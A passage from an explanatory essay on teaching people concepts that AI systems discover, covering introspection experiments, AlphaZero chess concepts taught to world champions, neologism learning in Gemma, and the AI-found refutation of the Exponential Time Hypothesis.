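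Another experiment tested whether models could report which influenced them more, a fact learned in training or a conflicting one stated in the prompt. The original researchers took the correct answers from the models' activations. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", again matched or beat the models' reports.

The result of a third experiment is harder to explain by the input. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey inserted concepts into the activations of Claude models, and the models sometimes detected them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated the idea with four public models and added trials where only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported insertions in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They seemed to detect that something was unusual but could not tell what kind of change had caused it. Singh,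 Linzen and Ravfogel could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, which may be better at telling the two apart. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could detect an insertion but could not identify the inserted concept.

Some results are more encouraging. Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Binder and others in which specially trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same information could. In a 2025 study by Plunkett and others, researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it. Such a report could still tell an operator how much weight a system usually gives to fuel or delay, but it might not reveal that the system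 had departed from its usual weights in a particular case.

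## Teaching people concepts that the machine found

Readers and self-reports have to describe a machine's knowledge in words its operator already has. Another approach is to teach operators the machine's concepts in advance, so that later messages can be short. If controllers could recognise the unnamed mixture of speeds, climb rates and spacing, and had a word for it, that one word would be enough to explain why a turn was better than a change of level.

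Here, a person understands a concept if they can use it in new cases without help. A controller who turns aircraft A because the screen advises it has only accepted a result, perhaps for good reasons. If they understood the mixture, they could look at unfamiliar traffic with the advice switched off and judge whether pilots were about to ask for new levels. They might not be able to explain how they knew, just as people can recognise a friend's walk but not describe it.

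### Finding a concept that nobody has named

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

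AlphaZero combines a neural network, which scores positions and moves, with a search through possible continuations. In any position, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that the preferred line contains more of the concept than a rejected line at every step. They looked for the vector *v* that minimises

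Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>*|, subject to *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> for every step *t*,

where *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> is the activation at the same point in the rejected one. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions at no cost, so in practice the preferred line has to win by some positive margin.

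Suppose an activation has three numbers, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1), the rejected line gives (2, 3, 2), and the margin is 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is *v* = (0, 0.5, 0), which scores the lines 2.5 and 1.5. It gives no weight to the first number, which is the same in both lines, or to the third, which differs less than the second. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising this sum tends to leave most entries at zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

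Many directions can fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added rejected lines that branched off later in the same sequence. They left out pairs in which AlphaZero gave both lines almost the same value, because its choice between them could have been arbitrary. They also allowed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, by reversing the inequality.

The resulting direction has no name, so to find out what it represents, the researchers collected other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same conditions. They used these positions and their solutions as chess puzzles, and the puzzles for each direction were meant to share an idea.

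### Useful to a machine and unusual among people

Most of these directions were useless for teaching, because they applied to only one position or matched something players already knew. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another AI could learn each concept from its puzzles. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

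This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the rest, 50 passes through a small set of puzzles brought the student to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. The puzzles may therefore have taught chess in general better than random positions did, as well as teaching one concept.

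The researchers looked for novel concepts in two ways. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves, to find concepts it had learned late. They then compared each concept with the network's activations on human and AlphaZero games.

The second comparison uses the span of a set of activations, meaning everything one can build by adding and scaling them. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while the same number from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. For each concept vector, Schut and colleagues measured how closely they could rebuild it from the *k* main directions in each set of games. Suppose a concept is (1, 2), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). Rebuilding the concept from the human direction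 leaves an error of 2, while using AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 1. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried.

The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first test. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both.

A concept can pass the novelty test and still be familiar to players. The test compares games, so it can miss that a grandmaster already knows an idea if the idea seldom appears in the sampled games. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since a new idea may be an old one applied to an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces.

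### Four champions and a retreating queen

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are in position to attack Black's weakened king on the right side of the board. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen to White's back row (Qc1) and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

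The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. A player who read only that description would have little idea when to retreat the queen.

The four players had all won world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player studied three or four concepts, different for each player, in three stages:

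1. They tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
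|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although the fourth hardly did. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that seems too small. The changes were whole numbers that added up to 11 puzzles, so with eight gains, three ties and two losses, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. Even then, the gain is probably not due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

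### What the players may have learned

The players had to apply something they had learned to new positions, so the experiment tested understanding and not just acceptance. It is less clear that they learned the particular concepts. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions could also teach a player to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas and are harder to influence in this way.

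A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions could have shown whether the players learned the concepts or merely learned to expect surprises. The AI students had such a group, but the grandmasters did not. The final test could also have included puzzles for concepts the player had not studied, and ordinary positions where the natural move is best. Players who had merely learned to expect surprises would have improved on the unstudied concepts too, and might have done worse on the ordinary positions.

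The method produces no written description of a concept, so the players' accounts cannot settle the question either. AlphaZero's ideas in two puzzles for the same concept look quite different. In the first, it moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. The advance weakens the position around Black's king and makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In the second, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what the two ideas have in common. The player who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four.

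They looked for clues to the new concept's meaning by measuring how it related to concepts that already had names. It was linked to gaining space and to recapturing material. These links helped explain the concept but did not define it.

The teaching was quick, with four worked examples per concept, but few other people could have learned as much from so few examples. Schut and colleagues say that other learners may need different teaching methods. They also did not test whether naming a concept and displaying that name during a game would help a trained player choose better moves, which is the most important test for short messages.

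### A new word for a language model

Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, called neologisms, for machine concepts. These words have to be precise enough to be informative but general enough to use often. Chess players say "fork" or "pin" because describing the arrangement of pieces each time would take too long.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added new words to a language model and asked it what they meant. A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small public model, and trained only that token's embedding.

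Each training example contained a question, a request such as "Give me a ~ answer" (with the new word in place of ~), and a response that showed the intended concept. None of the examples included a definition of the word. For one of the new words, every response was a single sentence. Training made these responses more likely and the model's ordinary responses less likely.

The researchers then asked the model for synonyms or a description of the new word. To test the answer, they replaced the word with it in the original request and checked whether the model still behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. It gives a score of

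(*x* − base) / (training − base),

where *x* is the result with the word or its replacement, "base" is the result without either, and "training" is the average for the training responses. Ordinary responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training responses averaged 1.2. A score of 98% therefore means about two sentences.

The table gives the scores for seven words, each trained on 700 questions with three responses per question and tested on 100 others.

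| What the training responses had in common | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words. Given only wrong answers as examples, the model described them as "a digital shrug". But a model can learn a concept that it cannot describe well, as the results for "like" show.

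### When "lack" meant "brief"

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an informal account of the work, describes an early experiment in which the researchers asked a model for synonyms of a word they had trained on single-sentence answers. The model's list included "lack", which the researchers took for a failure. But when they asked the model for "a lack answer", its responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was mostly a list of ingredients followed by "Repeat". The word also shortened the responses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

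Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it has the right effect on models but seems to people unrelated to the concept. Plug-in evaluation, like a reconstruction score, can therefore favour a description that is uninformative or misleading to the operator. Conversely, a synonym that looks sensible may not have the intended effect. "Detailed" was among the synonyms for the long-answer word, but asking for a detailed answer made responses slightly shorter.

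Some of the odd synonyms may be remnants of the words used to initialize the embeddings. In the main experiments, the embedding for each new word began as a copy of the one for "accurate" (for the three words about length) or "single" (for the other four). The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", while those for the wrong-answer word were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". An operator who learned that the wrong-answer word meant "tiny" would be badly misled.

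The longer descriptions have another weakness. The researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about each new word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into one instruction. Because the questions contained the new word, Gemma's answers could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", where the stronger model may have noticed how often Gemma used "like" in its answers. The same could happen with flattery if the answers were themselves flattering.

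A high score also doesn't mean that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers recommended random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, evidently because it made responses more wrong than the training examples and plug-in evaluation doesn't penalize exaggeration.

In all seven cases, people chose the concept and the model learned it. To close the concept gap, the method would have to teach people concepts that the model found. The closest case was a word trained on responses that Gemini considered more probable than its own usual response. This pattern comes from a machine and has no simple human name. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model was shown five examples in the prompt. The experiment measured how well the word controlled the model, so it doesn't show whether a person could learn to recognise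 these responses.

A network for air traffic cannot write text, so its developers could show a language model many situations where the unnamed mixture was present, train a new word on those examples and ask the model what the word means. But the model would describe whatever it had noticed in the examples, which might not be the mixture. The developers could test the description by giving it to controllers and checking whether they sort new traffic the way the network does.

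### Proofs that people accept before they understand them

In chess and air traffic, doubts about whether the machine is right complicate any test of understanding. In mathematics, these doubts mostly disappear because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. People can then be confident that the result is correct before they understand it.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that AI companies were confusing problem-solving with conceptual understanding. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for such understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, other mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until students can follow it in a textbook. The signatories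 fear that machines will produce results too quickly for this to happen, and that ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a machine's work, and that this need not be a flaw. This is reasonable for a science, but an operator who has to act in six minutes has no time to consult a group of experts, so somebody has to turn their shared understanding into training or a message beforehand.

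A test came in October, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some fixed *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

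OpenAI's algorithm, as Lance Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), needs roughly

2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

steps. The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O and using logarithms to base 2, the factor is still about 0.66 when *n* is 2<sup>100</sup>, far more variables than any computer could store. This algorithm is therefore unlikely to be of practical use, and most of its value lies in what people can learn from it.

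People learned little at first. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. The company's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, but the site that hosts the paper still labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Fortnow had not checked OpenAI's proof either, but wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Accepting the result without fully understanding it was reasonable because a Lean proof was available.

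### How quickly experts shortened the proof

People soon understood the result. By October 28, when Fortnow posted about it in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each published a simpler proof. Siggy, a blogger with a physics doctorate, then outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month after Fortnow's post, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained.

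Experts could also use the idea in new cases. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the result gives a faster way to simulate a type of theoretical computer that can follow many possible paths at once. Fortnow also explains that the algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Someone who had only accepted the theorem could not have worked out either point from its statement.

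The first explanation a machine produces can therefore be much harder than necessary, and people can sometimes simplify it within days. Part of the simplification came from explaining less. Fortnow notes that O'Donnell and Kintali aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound on the number of steps, which is sensible if the goal is to show that the hypothesis is false.

As with the clock networks, an explanation can be shorter when its reader knows more. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about randomised algorithms whose proof comes down to one formula. A person can see at once that a computer could evaluate the formula quickly, so an earlier post on the proof had not mentioned this step. Proving this step in Lean is very complicated because Lean requires every detail.

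The case is better evidence about length than about the concept gap, because the AI systems wrote their proofs in mathematical language, using ideas that specialists could already follow. Nobody had to find an unnamed variable among a network's activations. The case was also favourable because a famous hypothesis attracts leading experts. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams have agreed to work with OpenAI on verifying and studying the proof. Including the four people who published simpler versions, at least seven specialists had taken on this one result within five weeks.

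None of these accounts gives the number of hours the work took. The effort may be justified for a theorem that thousands of people will study, or for a concept every new controller will learn in training. It is harder to justify for a variable in one company's network, especially if the next version might not contain it.

### Learning by asking

A fixed set of examples cannot respond to what a particular learner finds confusing. Schut and colleagues therefore suggest letting players question AlphaZero by playing against it. In the Qc1 position, a player who preferred Rxh5 could try it, see AlphaZero's reply and keep playing until the attack failed. The player would then learn why the natural plan was wrong, which the solution alone does not explain. Schut and colleagues also expect that more time would lead to deeper insights.

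Kambhampati and colleagues similarly propose that a system should teach a missing concept with methods from tutoring software. Neither proposal includes an experiment that compares dialogue with studying examples.

Mazor and Pass are a real case of learning through conversation. In a statement that Cook quotes, they say they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions, although the main ideas were their own. They call it "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches to the proof. Because ChatGPT also helped with the writing, we can't tell from this case how much faster they learned, but it shows experts using one AI system to understand what others had found.

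AlphaZero's replies on the board are its actual moves, so they show what it would play, though the player still has to work out why. A language model can state a reason in plain words, but the reason may be made up. Mazor and Pass could check each step of an argument for themselves, but a controller who asked a language model about the unnamed mixture could not check its answer that way.

A simulator would teach controllers better. They could send aircraft A down, watch another pilot ask for its level a few minutes later, then change the surrounding traffic and try again. If the simulator reproduced real pilots' requests, its results would not depend on anyone's description of the mixture. But if it generated those requests from the network's own predictions, controllers would also learn the network's mistakes.
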